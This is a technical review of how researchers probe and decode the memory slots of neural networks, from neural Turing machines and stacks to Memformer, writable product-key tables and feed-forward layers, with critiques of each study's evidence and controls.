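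The controller computes a write vector while the triple is in its input, so it is unsurprising that the vector can be decoded. Decoding the key is better evidence, because the network received no input while it was answering and had to assemble the key from what it had stored or worked out earlier. The decoder had never been trained on keys, so its success on them suggests that keys and slot contents use a similar code. Content lookup would encourage this, since it compares the two directly.

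The write plot for this task labels each slot with a triple. The caption implies that the decoder produced these labels, but according to the methods section they are the input triples, placed beside the slots that received the strongest write at the same steps. The labels therefore show which input each slot's content came from. Graves and colleagues also sorted the slots by the order in which they were written, so sharp writes to separate slots always form a diagonal.

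They report no accuracy for the decoder. A triple is correct only if all nine digits are, so 95% accuracy on each digit would give about 63% of triples correct if the errors were independent. The published diagrams leave out stations and lines that did not occur in the example, so readers couldn't see any probability the decoder gave to them. The example supports their account of how the network finds its way, but it doesn't show how reliably the decoder reads slots.

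### An action stored before the cue

In the block puzzle, Graves and colleagues decoded the network's first action for a goal, which was not in the input. The puzzle had a three-by-three board with up to six numbered blocks, and the network had seven possible actions, which were to move a block from one column to another or to pass. They wanted to know whether the memory already contained the first action when the network stored the goal, before the cue to carry it out.

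They ran 800 episodes. In each, they treated any slot with a read weight above 0.01 when the cue arrived as a slot for the chosen goal. They then took each slot's contents from when the network had last written to it, up to about 60 steps before the first action, and averaged them into one vector. They trained a logistic regression to predict the first five actions from this vector. Over 100 random splits into training and test episodes, it predicted the first action with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for predictions based only on how common each action was at that point.

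Graves and colleagues concluded that the network had written its decision to memory before acting on it, and so had learned to make a plan. The timing supports this conclusion. Because the goal was chosen at random, the network presumably stored similar information for the other goals.

A simpler explanation, however, is that the network could have stored the constraints along with the positions of the blocks and chosen the first action later. It receives the board at every step, including the steps when it receives the goals. The first action depends only on the constraints and the positions, so the decoder might have computed it from them. The 17% baseline does not rule this out, because it uses neither the goal nor the board.

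A better baseline would be the same logistic regression trained on the raw constraints and board positions. If it also reached about 89%, the result would show only that the network had copied its input. I expect it would do worse, because choosing a move means relating where a block is to where it should go, and a linear model of the separate facts can't do this in general. The planning explanation is therefore plausible, but the experiment does not establish it.

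The selection of slots may also help the decoder, because it depends on what the network reads when the cue arrives, and by then the network may be biased towards the constraint it will satisfy first. Averaging all the slots written for the goal, whether or not the network read them, would avoid this.

"Plan" may also be too strong a word for one action. The figure plots decoding accuracy for all five actions, but Graves and colleagues give a number only for the first. Even decoding all five perfectly would not show whether the network later used the stored actions or worked them out again from the constraints.

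They also plotted the averaged vectors with t-SNE, a method that arranges vectors in two dimensions so that nearby vectors tend to stay close together. Vectors for goals with the same letter formed groups. This is weaker evidence that the network worked anything out for itself, because the letter was part of the input with every constraint, and the network needs to store it in some form to find the right goal when the cue gives that letter. The plot confirms that the network stores the letter, but the distances between groups in a t-SNE plot do not reliably measure how similar the goals' codes are.

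### Checking a hypothesised algorithm

A probe needs labels, and it is not always clear which to try. Wang and colleagues derived theirs from a guess about the algorithm the network had learned. They compared the memory table of a neural Turing machine with a stack, using the same type of LSTM controller for both. The network reads the stack only at the top, and pushing a new item moves the others down.

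The networks had to reverse sequences of random nine-entry binary vectors. Both learned to do this on sequences of up to five vectors and still worked when tested on sequences of up to ten. Wang and colleagues then ran each network on 500 sequences of equal length and averaged what it did at each step. In the neural Turing machine, the expected address, or weighted mean index, moved in one direction during the input and in the opposite direction during the output.

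From this they proposed an algorithm in which the network writes the first vector to slot 17 and moves forward one slot for each new vector. At the end marker, the read head starts at the last slot written and moves backward. With 20 slots and five vectors, the network writes to slots 17, 18, 19, 0 and 1, then reads them in reverse order. For the stack, they proposed that the network pushes every vector and then repeatedly outputs and removes the top one.

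They checked these proposals against the slot contents in four steps:

1. Collect the contents of one slot at one step from all 500 sequences.
2. Label each vector with what the proposed algorithm would have stored there.
3. Plot the vectors with t-SNE.
4. See whether vectors with the same label form clusters.

Wang and colleagues used only the binary forms of the numbers 1 to 9 as inputs, to keep the number of labels small. Under the proposed algorithm, slot 17 holds the first vector, so its contents should cluster by the first number. Labelling them by the second number should mix the labels, because the numbers are independent. The plots showed clear clusters for the proposed labels in both the table and the stack, and mixed labels in the examples that deliberately used a wrong hypothesis.

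This is a better test than inspecting a single heatmap, because the same explanation has to fit hundreds of sequences and the wrong labels show that the method can fail. But Wang and colleagues judged the clusters only by eye. A simple numerical score would be how often a vector's nearest neighbour in the original space has the same label, compared with about 11% by chance. This score would also show how much worse the wrong labels do, and it would not depend on the t-SNE settings.

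Clean clusters also don't show that a slot holds nothing else. If slot 17 contained both the first number and a trace of the second, each cluster for the first number could divide into smaller groups. The test also could not show whether the slots stored five of the nine entries faithfully, because the numbers 1 to 9 need only four binary digits and those five entries were always zero.

### Arithmetic with a stack

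Wang and colleagues applied the method to a harder task, evaluating expressions without brackets. The slash meant the remainder after division, and the network had to reduce every intermediate result to its last digit. In 8 + 6 * 3 / 2 − 4, for example, 6 * 3 gives 18, which becomes 8. The remainder of 8 divided by 2 is 0, and 8 + 0 − 4 gives 4. Keeping every result between 0 and 9 made it easier to collect enough examples of each label.

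Training expressions contained up to 14 plus or minus signs, and test expressions up to 20. Only the network with the stack generalised. The neural Turing machine did better than the networks without external memory, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the number of signs grew. Wang and colleagues analysed only the stack network, so their study does not explain what went wrong in the neural Turing machine's table.

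The analysis used 500 expressions with the same structure as the example. When a plus or minus sign arrived, the probability of pushing fell to zero and the expected number of removals rose to about three, suggesting that the network was emptying its stack. At a multiplication or remainder sign, the network seemed to push a partial result together with the operator. In the example, it would push "6 times" and combine it with the 3 that followed.

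The stack contents again clustered by the labels this hypothesis predicted, and a wrong label gave a disordered plot. These plots support the claim about what the stack stored, but they don't test the other part of the hypothesis, that the controller keeps intermediate results and pending operators in its own hidden state.

### Reading slots with the network's own output layers

Researchers can sometimes decode a slot using the parts of the network that already turn memory contents into an answer, without training a separate probe. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) does this with a network that answers questions about stories. Each slot has a key, which is fixed after training, and contents, which the network updates as it reads. Each slot also has a gate that opens when a sentence matches the slot's key or contents.

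To make the slots easier to interpret, Henaff and colleagues set each key to the vector for a word in the story, such as "Mary" or "milk". They therefore chose which person or object each slot was linked to, while the network had to learn what to record about each one.

If $\mathbf{q}$ is the question and $\mathbf{u}$ the vector read from memory, the network scores the possible answers as

$$\mathbf{y} = R\,\phi(\mathbf{q} + H\mathbf{u})$$

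where $R$ has one row for each word, $H$ is a learned matrix and $\phi$ is a simple function applied to each entry. To decode slot $j$, Henaff and colleagues compared $\phi(H\mathbf{h}_j)$, where $\mathbf{h}_j$ is the slot's contents, with each row of $R$. This is roughly the answer the network would give if it read only that slot and received no question. They call the scores cosine distances, but higher values mean closer words, so they are similarities.

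Their published example is a story that ends with the question "where is the milk?"

| Slot's key | Closest word | Similarity | Location at the end of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| football | hallway | 0.135 | hallway |
| milk | garden | 0.111 | garden |
| John | kitchen | 0.501 | kitchen |
| Mary | garden | 0.442 | garden |
| Sandra | hallway | 0.394 | hallway |
| Daniel | hallway | 0.689 | hallway |
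| bedroom | hallway | 0.367 | not applicable |
| kitchen | kitchen | 0.483 | not applicable |
| garden | garden | 0.281 | not applicable |
| hallway | hallway | 0.475 | not applicable |

All six people and objects have the right location, including the five the question did not ask about. Even random guessing among the story's four places would get all six right only once in 4,096 attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The decoding used no separately trained probe, which might have learned the task itself.

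Henaff and colleagues found nothing useful in the slots for places, probably because this type of question never asks who is in a room. Three of these slots decode to their own names. These names may be left over from the slots' starting values, since the network fills each slot with its key before the story begins. So a recognisable word in a slot may not be something the network stored while reading.

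The second-closest word for Sandra's slot was "kitchen", where she had been before she went to the hallway. This could be a trace of the older fact, because the network adds new material to the vector and rescales it instead of erasing the old content. But this is one story, and most of the other second-closest words are not old locations. The readable version had an error of 3.0% on this type of question, compared with 1.2% when the network learned its own keys, a difference Henaff and colleagues did not consider significant.

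The same idea works for images. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) added a memory to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input with an encoder and reconstructs it with a decoder. The network learns the memory's contents during training, and they stay fixed afterwards. For each input, it blends a few slots similar to the compressed input and passes the result to the decoder. One version, trained only on handwritten nines, had 100 slots.

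To see what the slots held, Gong and colleagues picked some at random and decoded each one separately. The images were blurry and noisy but recognisable as different forms of the digit nine. They attribute the blur to the decoder receiving a single slot, when it usually receives a combination of slots.

They conclude that the slots record typical patterns from the training images. The decoded images fit that conclusion, but this decoder had learned to draw only nines, so it might turn many other vectors into something like a nine. Passing random vectors of similar size through it would show how much of the shape comes from the slot. The differences between the decoded images are stronger evidence, because the same decoder produced each image from a different slot.

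*FocusMem* (2026) uses a language model in a similar way. Its agent operates graphical interfaces and stores its history as blocks of vectors. To decode a block, the researchers give it to the agent's own model with a question, such as which part of the task remains, and withhold the original history and the current screen. The model answers with a sentence instead of a label. It could guess from what usually happens in such tasks, though the researchers instruct it in the prompt not to invent anything. Asking the same question with an unrelated block would give a useful baseline.

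### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn almost any task from vectors that identify the input, so it might predict a label that the network never represented in any usable form. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes on vectors from ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, to predict the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags.

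The control task gives every distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. ELMo's training provides no information about these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
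| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task but differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend simple probes, although more complex ones were more accurate on a harder task about sentence structure. Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, did not reliably improve selectivity.

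They also compared trained and untrained layers. A linear probe was about equally accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) and on a layer with random weights (96.3%), but its selectivity was higher on ELMo's layer (31.4 versus 20.6). The probe on the untrained layer evidently relied more on recognising individual words.

Researchers still use this method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same control to part-of-speech tagging, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The control task may therefore be much easier than the real one and unlike natural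 language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting a language model scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that random labels keep the answer out of the representation. If the representation identifies the word, it contains everything needed to look up the random label. Selectivity is more useful for comparing probes on the same data than as an absolute measure of what information a network contains.

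For memory slots, the right control depends on how the probe might succeed on its own. With the Underground decoder, one could assign each three-digit number a random replacement and train the same nine classifiers to predict the new digits. A linear decoder that only reads the original digits should do much worse. In the block puzzle, the comparison with raw inputs is more useful, because the main worry is that the decoder computes the action from copied inputs. Assigning a random action to each combination of board and goal would be a poor control there, because most combinations in the test episodes would presumably be new, so the decoder could not have memorised their actions.

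A probe could also use a position marker stored with the data as a shortcut to predict any label that changes over a sequence. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a robot controller's memory slots explained 92% of the variation in elapsed time on one task and 89% on another, although the controller received no time stamps. In the demonstrations, the number of completed repetitions rose with time, so a probe for repetitions was partly measuring time.

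*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often for earlier positions, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone, and the paper includes two controls for this. One gives every state at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recognise position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position no longer helps to tell them apart.

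Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other. The same controls would work for slots, with the step at which the network wrote to a slot replacing the position in the chain.

### Information the network does not use

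Control tasks test what a probe can learn by itself, but not whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the model's final layer still recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The model had the information in some form but did not turn it into the right output. A memory slot could likewise contain a correct fact that has no effect on the answer.

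*TTT in VLA Models* (2026), which studies robot controllers that update part of their weights as they run, distinguishes how well a probe can decode the memory from how much the memory contributes to decisions. It proposes measuring that contribution by replacing the memory with one from a different history while keeping everything else the same.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared what a probe can decode from a language model with what the model uses. The researchers took a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones and divided the model's activity into many features. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each matched the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's output was to it. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features important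 only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe had therefore found some features the model used, but its weights alone could not show which ones.

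## Memory slots that language models write while they run

A transformer can use recent text without memory slots. Each attention layer stores a key and a value for every token (a word or part of a word). For each new token, the layer compares the token's query with all the stored keys and takes a weighted sum of the values. This store keeps tokens separate, so the model can retrieve any one of them. But the store grows with the text, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Developers therefore limit how much recent text a model can use, and the model loses access to anything earlier.

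Memory slots let a language model carry information past the limit of its context window. An earlier design, Transformer-XL (2019), kept the hidden vectors of past tokens in a fixed-size queue and dropped the oldest. Wu, Lan and colleagues argued in *Memformer* (2020) that a queue still has a maximum range. A fixed set of slots that the model rewrites has no maximum range in principle, because a slot can hold a fact until something replaces it.

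The simplest slots of this kind are memory tokens. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) traces them to the Memory Transformer of 2020, which put a few learned vectors in front of the input and let every token attend to them. The Recurrent Memory Transformer of 2022 splits a long text into segments. In each segment, the memory vectors take part in attention alongside the new tokens, and the model passes the updated vectors to the next segment.

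*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that several past tokens may become entangled in one memory vector, so the model can no longer look them up individually. The survey reports the same problem in Trellis and Lattice, which keep explicit key and value slots. Strong attention to a memory token may also have nothing to do with stored text. Researchers added similar tokens, called registers, to vision models to absorb abnormally large activations that had spoiled the models' attention maps.

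### Three kinds of slot in Memformer

Wu and colleagues' language model had 1,024 memory slots and processed text in segments of 128 tokens. It read from the slots in every encoder layer but wrote to them only once per segment, after the last layer.

In a neural Turing machine, each write distributes its weight over the slots. Memformer reverses this, so that each slot distributes its weight over possible sources, namely its own old contents and the tokens of the new segment:

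$$\tilde{\mathbf{m}}(i) = \alpha_i\,\mathbf{m}_t(i) + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, and the weights for one slot sum to 1. Slots can't attend to one another, which prevents them from overwriting each other. The model divides the attention scores by a small number, 0.125 in the language model, so that each slot concentrates on few sources.

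A forgetting step follows. The model adds a learned vector $\mathbf{b}_i$ to each slot and rescales the result to length 1:

$$\mathbf{m}_{t+1}(i) = \frac{\tilde{\mathbf{m}}(i)+\mathbf{b}_i}{\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{m}}(i)+\mathbf{b}_i\rVert}$$

A slot that receives nothing new drifts toward the direction of $\mathbf{b}_i$, which is also its starting state.

Wu and colleagues trained the model on Wikipedia articles and examined the weights $\alpha$ while it processed a document. They sorted the slots roughly into three types and plotted one example of each. They don't give a share for the mixed type, so the table shows the remainder after subtracting the other two shares.

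| Example | Where the slot's attention goes | Share of slots in mid-document |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 300 | To its own contents | 60–80% |
| Slot 250 | Partly to its own contents, partly to tokens | About 10–35% |
| Slot 355 | Entirely to tokens | 5–10% |

At the start of a document, nearly all the slots got their content from tokens, so the model seems to fill its memory early and then update it selectively. Wu and colleagues conclude that slots such as slot 300 can carry information from much earlier in the text.

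A slot that attends to its own contents can still change, because the forgetting step still applies. Wu and colleagues don't give the length of slot 300's forgetting vector. Suppose the vector has length 1.15, the value they quote for some other slots, and is at right angles to the slot's contents. By their formula, the slot's cosine similarity to its original contents would then fall to about 0.66 after one segment and 0.15 after three, even with all its attention on itself. The average article in their data has about 28 segments. A model might still use a faint trace, but comparing a slot's contents across segments would test retention better than looking at the attention weights.

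The attention weights reveal even less about what the slots contain. For the 60 to 80% of slots that attend to themselves, the plot shows only that the content was already there. Wu and colleagues plotted slot 355's attention over one example sentence and found it concentrated on some of the names and verbs. They interpret this as a compressed representation of the sentence. But a token's value vector already mixes in other parts of the text, as do the vectors a recurrent controller writes, so attention to a name doesn't establish that the slot stored the name. A probe trained on the contents of slot 355 could test whether it did.

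Slot 355 also had an unusually long forgetting vector, with a length of 3.20. This vector does not change after training, so the slot's rapid turnover is due at least partly to its index rather than to the particular text.

The memory as a whole improved perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). The best version of the language model had a perplexity of 22.74, compared with 25.57 for one without memory. But the benefit was not proportional to the number of slots. In a version that generated images of handwritten digits, perplexity was 1.745 without memory, 1.627 with one slot and 1.594 with 64.

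### Rewriting a large table by gradient descent

Memformer updates every slot after every segment, which would take a lot of computation for a very large table. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) changes only the slots that the model has just read. It adapts the product-key table of Lample and colleagues, whose contents stay fixed after training, so that the model can write to it while running. The table's keys and values are called "fast weights" because they change during use, and the rest of the model has ordinary "slow" weights.

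Their test models were small, with 12 layers and about 112 million parameters before the tables were added. Each table had 262,144 slots. A memory layer processes text in chunks, normally of 512 tokens:

1. For each token, it computes a query, a value vector and a gate between 0 and 1.
2. It finds the eight slots whose keys best match the query and blends their value rows into a prediction.
3. It outputs a mixture of this prediction and the token's own value vector. The higher the gate, the more the prediction counts.
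4. At the end of the chunk, it compares each prediction with the value vector of the token that came next, and changes the value rows to reduce the difference.

The last step is what writes to memory. If $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_t$ is the prediction at token $t$, $\mathbf{v}_{t+1}$ the value vector of the next token and $g_t$ the gate, the layer takes one step of gradient descent on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_t\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_{t+1}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}_t\rVert^2$$

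Working out the gradient gives the change to each value row $V_i$:

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t g_t\,s_{t,i}\,(\mathbf{v}_{t+1}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}_t)$$

Here $s_{t,i}$ is the read weight of slot $i$ at token $t$, and $n_i$ is the number of times the chunk's tokens read that slot. The layer also uses the read weights, scaled by the gate, as write weights. It waits until the end of the chunk to write, so a prediction can't use values from later tokens.

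A write adds a correction to the old row instead of replacing it with the new value. Suppose a token has a gate of 1 and no other token reads the same slots. If all the read weight falls on one slot, the correction makes its row equal to the target. If the weight is spread evenly over eight slots, each row moves by an eighth of the error, and the next prediction moves only an eighth of the way to the target. Four such writes would close about 41% of the gap.

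This may partly explain why the models benefited from rereading. Zhao and Jones hid five facts in a text of about 4,000 tokens, each with a four-character identifier and a six-digit number, and asked the models for one of the numbers. Many of the models without full attention were right less than 10% of the time after one reading, over 50% after two and over 70% after further readings. In a separate test, stopping all updates to the tables clearly increased perplexity on long documents but had less effect on short ones, so the material written at run time, at least as a whole, affects the model's predictions.

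Models that could already attend to the whole text made little use of the tables. Their gates stayed close to zero, and since the gate also scales the writes, the models would have stored little. Zhao and Jones increased such models' use of the tables by restricting attention to the last 512 tokens for most of training.

### When use collapses onto a few slots

A sparse table can waste most of its capacity if a few keys match nearly every query, because the model then reads and rewrites the same slots and leaves the others idle. This is known as slot collapse. Zhao and Jones counter it with a second loss, which changes only the keys.

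For each of the table's two lists of 512 half-keys, the layer averages the weights the half-keys received over the chunk, giving two distributions $\bar{\mathbf{p}}^1$ and $\bar{\mathbf{p}}^2$. It then adjusts the keys to increase the entropy $H$ of both, which is highest when use is even:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{addr}} = -H(\bar{\mathbf{p}}^1)-H(\bar{\mathbf{p}}^2)$$

Because the loss uses averages, a single token can still concentrate on a few slots, as long as different tokens use different ones.

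Zhao and Jones measured slot use over stretches of about 32,000 tokens, which is just enough to read every slot once at eight reads per token. They compared the normal model with one whose reconstruction loss adjusted the keys as well as the values. LAMBADA contains passages from novels, and LC64 contains long web documents.

| Test text | Second loss | Slots read at least once | Reads that went to a slot read more than once |
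|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Yes | 32.1% | 83.1% |
| LAMBADA | No | 12.0% | 94.9% |
| LC64 | Yes | 28.4% | 85.2% |
| LC64 | No | 8.0% | 96.4% |

The loss roughly tripled the number of slots in use, and the model without it did worse at retrieving hidden numbers. But use remained far from even, since choosing slots at random would have reached about 63% of them. One possible reason is that the loss balances the use of half-keys, not slots. If every token paired a half-key in one list with the half-key at the same position in the other, the model could use both lists perfectly evenly while using only 512 slots.

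The last column matters most for anyone inspecting the table. The model writes to the slots it reads, so even with the loss, about five in six writes went to a slot that received at least one other write in the same stretch of text. Most slots in active use therefore likely hold a mixture of more than one write.

### Tracing a six-digit number

Zhao and Jones traced one answer. The model had read a text four times and had to give 777143, the number for the identifier f2de. Two of its layers had writable tables, so it read 16 slots for each digit. For every slot, the published trace shows the token whose query last wrote there, the token that followed it and some surrounding text. It also marks whether the following token matches the correct next digit.

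These labels must come from a log of writes, because Zhao and Jones describe them as the content from the latest update and mention no decoder that turns a value row back into text. A label therefore shows where a slot's content came from, as the logs of La Rosa and colleagues do, rather than what the slot decodes to.

The labels are incomplete even as a record of where a slot's content came from. Zhao and Jones note that a slot may contain information from earlier updates, which they left out to save space. In this test, the model updated its tables only once per reading, after the whole text, and averaged the corrections from all the tokens that had read the same slot. A label with a single token could therefore leave out others that contributed just as much.

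Zhao and Jones say that most of the slots held the correct digit. In the printed example, the share is closer to half, ranging from 3 of 16 slots for the second digit to 13 of 16 for the third. The repeated 7s may inflate that share, because a slot written at the wrong 7 still counts as a match.

The first digit was harder to find. Five slots pointed to the right number, but about as many pointed to 385738, which belonged to another identifier. According to Zhao and Jones, wrong slots usually share the current token with the right ones but not the text before it. They attribute the errors to imperfect matching rather than a failure to store the number. This is plausible for the first digit, since the same words introduced every number and only the identifier differed.

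The model still produced all six digits correctly, apparently by combining the slots. The trace doesn't include read weights, so it is unclear whether the correct slots dominated the blend or other parts of the model corrected it. Deleting the slots marked as correct and rerunning the question would help answer this.

A few labels mention identifiers, such as 1c66, that were not among the five in the text. These are probably left over from an earlier test, which would mean the model started with old facts still in memory. Other slots on the list were empty but still counted toward the eight that each table returned.

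This is one answer from one model. Zhao and Jones tested 500 texts at each length, so they could have reported the share of correct slots for right and wrong answers separately. If the share were much higher for right answers, that would be better evidence that the model depends on these slots.

### A gate that opens for rare names

Zhao and Jones also plotted the gate for each token of the Wikipedia article about Sakana AI, their employer. They shortened the chunks to 32 tokens because the article is short. In the lower of the two memory layers, the gate was high almost everywhere. In the upper layer, it rose mainly for rare names such as "David Ha" and "Ren Ito". They conclude that the model uses its slow weights for general language and its memory for new, text-specific names.

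However, the layer computes the gate from the token's hidden vector before it searches the table, so a high value doesn't mean the search found anything. When a name first appears, the table presumably holds nothing from the article about it, but a high gate is still useful because it strengthens the write. The plot thus shows which tokens the upper layer prioritizes for storage and lookup, but not whether it stored them successfully. Like the trace, the plot is one example, although Zhao and Jones show a second for the introduction to their own paper.

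Stored material also doesn't last indefinitely. When Zhao and Jones ran their models on six unfamiliar collections of text, the models adapted quickly to new material but did not retain what they had learned from earlier collections. A slot's label can therefore go out of date as the model processes more text.

### Other memories written at run time

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LM2*, added a bank of 2,048 slots to a language model based on Llama 3, with a memory module in each of its 16 blocks. Tokens read the slots by attention, and gates modelled on those of the LSTM control how much new material enters and how much old material remains:

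$$M_{t+1} = g_{\text{in}}\cdot\tanh(E_{\text{mem}}) + g_{\text{forget}}\cdot M_t$$

The new material $E_{\text{mem}}$ is a weighted average of the slots' existing contents, after a learned transformation. The input sets the weights and the input gate, but the formula doesn't add the input's own vector. $E_{\text{mem}}$ has one row per token, while the memory has one entry per slot, and Kang and colleagues don't explain how they match the two. Readers therefore can't tell from the published formula which tokens contributed to a given slot.

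According to *LM2 LargeMemoryModels*, an unofficial online summary, the LM2 paper uses Neuron Explainer to study what the memory slots store. In this tool, a language model describes what a unit responds to. Slot 1679 appeared to respond to factual questions and answers, and another slot to structural markers. Such descriptions are based on when a slot is active, not on its contents. The summary also reports that attention between tokens and slots shifted towards more relevant tokens after updates during use.

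The accuracy results suggest that the slots do more than help the model use text it can't read directly. On bAbI questions with no added text, where the model can read the whole story directly, Kang and colleagues' model scored 92.5%, compared with 75.0% for a model of the same size without memory. With at least 8,000 tokens of other text added to the stories, the scores were 39.9% and 31.2%. Memory added more percentage points on the short stories, so some of the slots' activity may reflect extra computation on text the model can already read.

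*MemOnce* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids overwriting stored vectors. Its model divides past text into segments and adds the final-layer vectors of the last eighth of each segment's tokens to a growing bank, most of which can be stored outside the graphics processor's memory. For each new input, the model retrieves the most similar stored vectors, adds the most recent ones, and converts them all into keys and values for its attention layers. With a version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5, this reduced the memory needed for past context by a factor of 1,313 at a million tokens, and average performance on five memory benchmarks was 5.77% better than with the full context.

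Retrievals are easier to trace in this design because each stored vector comes from a known token and never changes, and the model makes one selection per input that all the attention layers share. In Zhao and Jones's tables, each layer makes a new selection for every token. But the token's text is still a poor label for the vector, as it was for the delimiter slots in the associative recall task, because Nie and colleagues keep only the vectors from the end of each segment and expect them to summarise the whole segment.

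## Memory slots learned in training

Each slot in the product-key tables of Lample and colleagues has a key, which determines how strongly an input activates the slot, and a value, which is the vector the slot adds to the layer's output. Training sets both, and they stay the same whatever the current input is, so researchers study a slot by searching a whole corpus for the inputs that activate it.

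Most language models have no such table, but one of their standard components has nearly the same form.

### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer as a sum over slots (leaving out constant terms):

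$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

The key $\mathbf{k}_i$ is a row of the layer's first weight matrix, and the value $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the matching row of the second. The coefficient $f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)$ acts as a read weighting, and in their model $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The main difference from the memory of Sukhbaatar and colleagues is that these coefficients do not have to sum to 1, so an input can strongly activate many slots at once.

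The formula also holds for a layer with random weights, so it doesn't show that the slots store anything recognisable. Geva and colleagues looked for evidence in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. It had 4,096 slots per layer, or 65,536 in total.

### Naming a slot from its strongest inputs

Their method has since become a common way to label the parts of a network:

1. Pick some slots. They drew ten at random from each layer, 160 in all.
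2. Run every sentence of the training text through the model and record each slot's coefficient after every word.
3. For each slot, keep the 25 sentence beginnings that produced the highest coefficients.
4. Have a person describe any pattern that occurs in at least three of the 25.

The annotators, graduate students in language processing, found at least one pattern for every slot and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65–80% of the retrieved texts. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, usually a shared last word. For example, one slot in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upward, more patterns were topics, such as television shows for a slot in layer 16. Deleting the last word of an input also changed the slots' coefficients less in the upper layers, which supports this division between lower and upper layers without relying on the annotators' labels.

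The labels describe only the inputs that activated a slot most strongly. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the slots in a layer, so the average slot must have been active on a similar share of inputs. The training text had over 100 million tokens, so an average slot was activated at least about ten million times, and its label is based on the 25 strongest activations. A slot labelled "television shows" may do something else in the rest. Geva and colleagues also did not compare the slots with random keys, whose strongest inputs might share words or topics too.

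To interpret the values, they multiplied each one by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into word scores. They took the highest-scoring word as the value's prediction and compared it with the word that actually followed the slot's strongest input. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers, they matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is still rare but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. The lower layers may encode words differently from the final layer, in which case this decoding would fail even if their values held useful information.

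Some individual slots fit the key-value account very well. The value of one slot in layer 15 favoured "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 inputs that activated the slot most strongly, such as "owing in large". But the model seldom relied on a single slot for its prediction. In at least 68% of 4,000 test inputs, a layer's combined output favoured a word that none of its slots favoured individually. When at least one slot agreed with the layer, the word was often a very common one, such as "the" or "of".

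### Comparing native slots with sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a layer's activity into features that are easier to interpret. It rebuilds the layer's output $\mathbf{x}$ from a set of features, and its training encourages only a few of them to be active at once:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{x}W_{\text{enc}}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})\,W_{\text{dec}}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

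ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder has its own keys, in $W_{\text{enc}}$, and values, in $W_{\text{dec}}$. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked whether these are easier to interpret than the feed-forward layer's native slots. They ran a standard set of tests on five language models. The table gives their main results for layer 13 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The "top 10" column keeps only the ten most active native slots for each token, and the last column is for a layer with random weights.

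| Test | Sparse autoencoder | Native slots | Native slots, top 10 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the output's variation reproduced | 0.699 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Splitting of one simple concept over several features (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that predicts properties such as sentiment from the features | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
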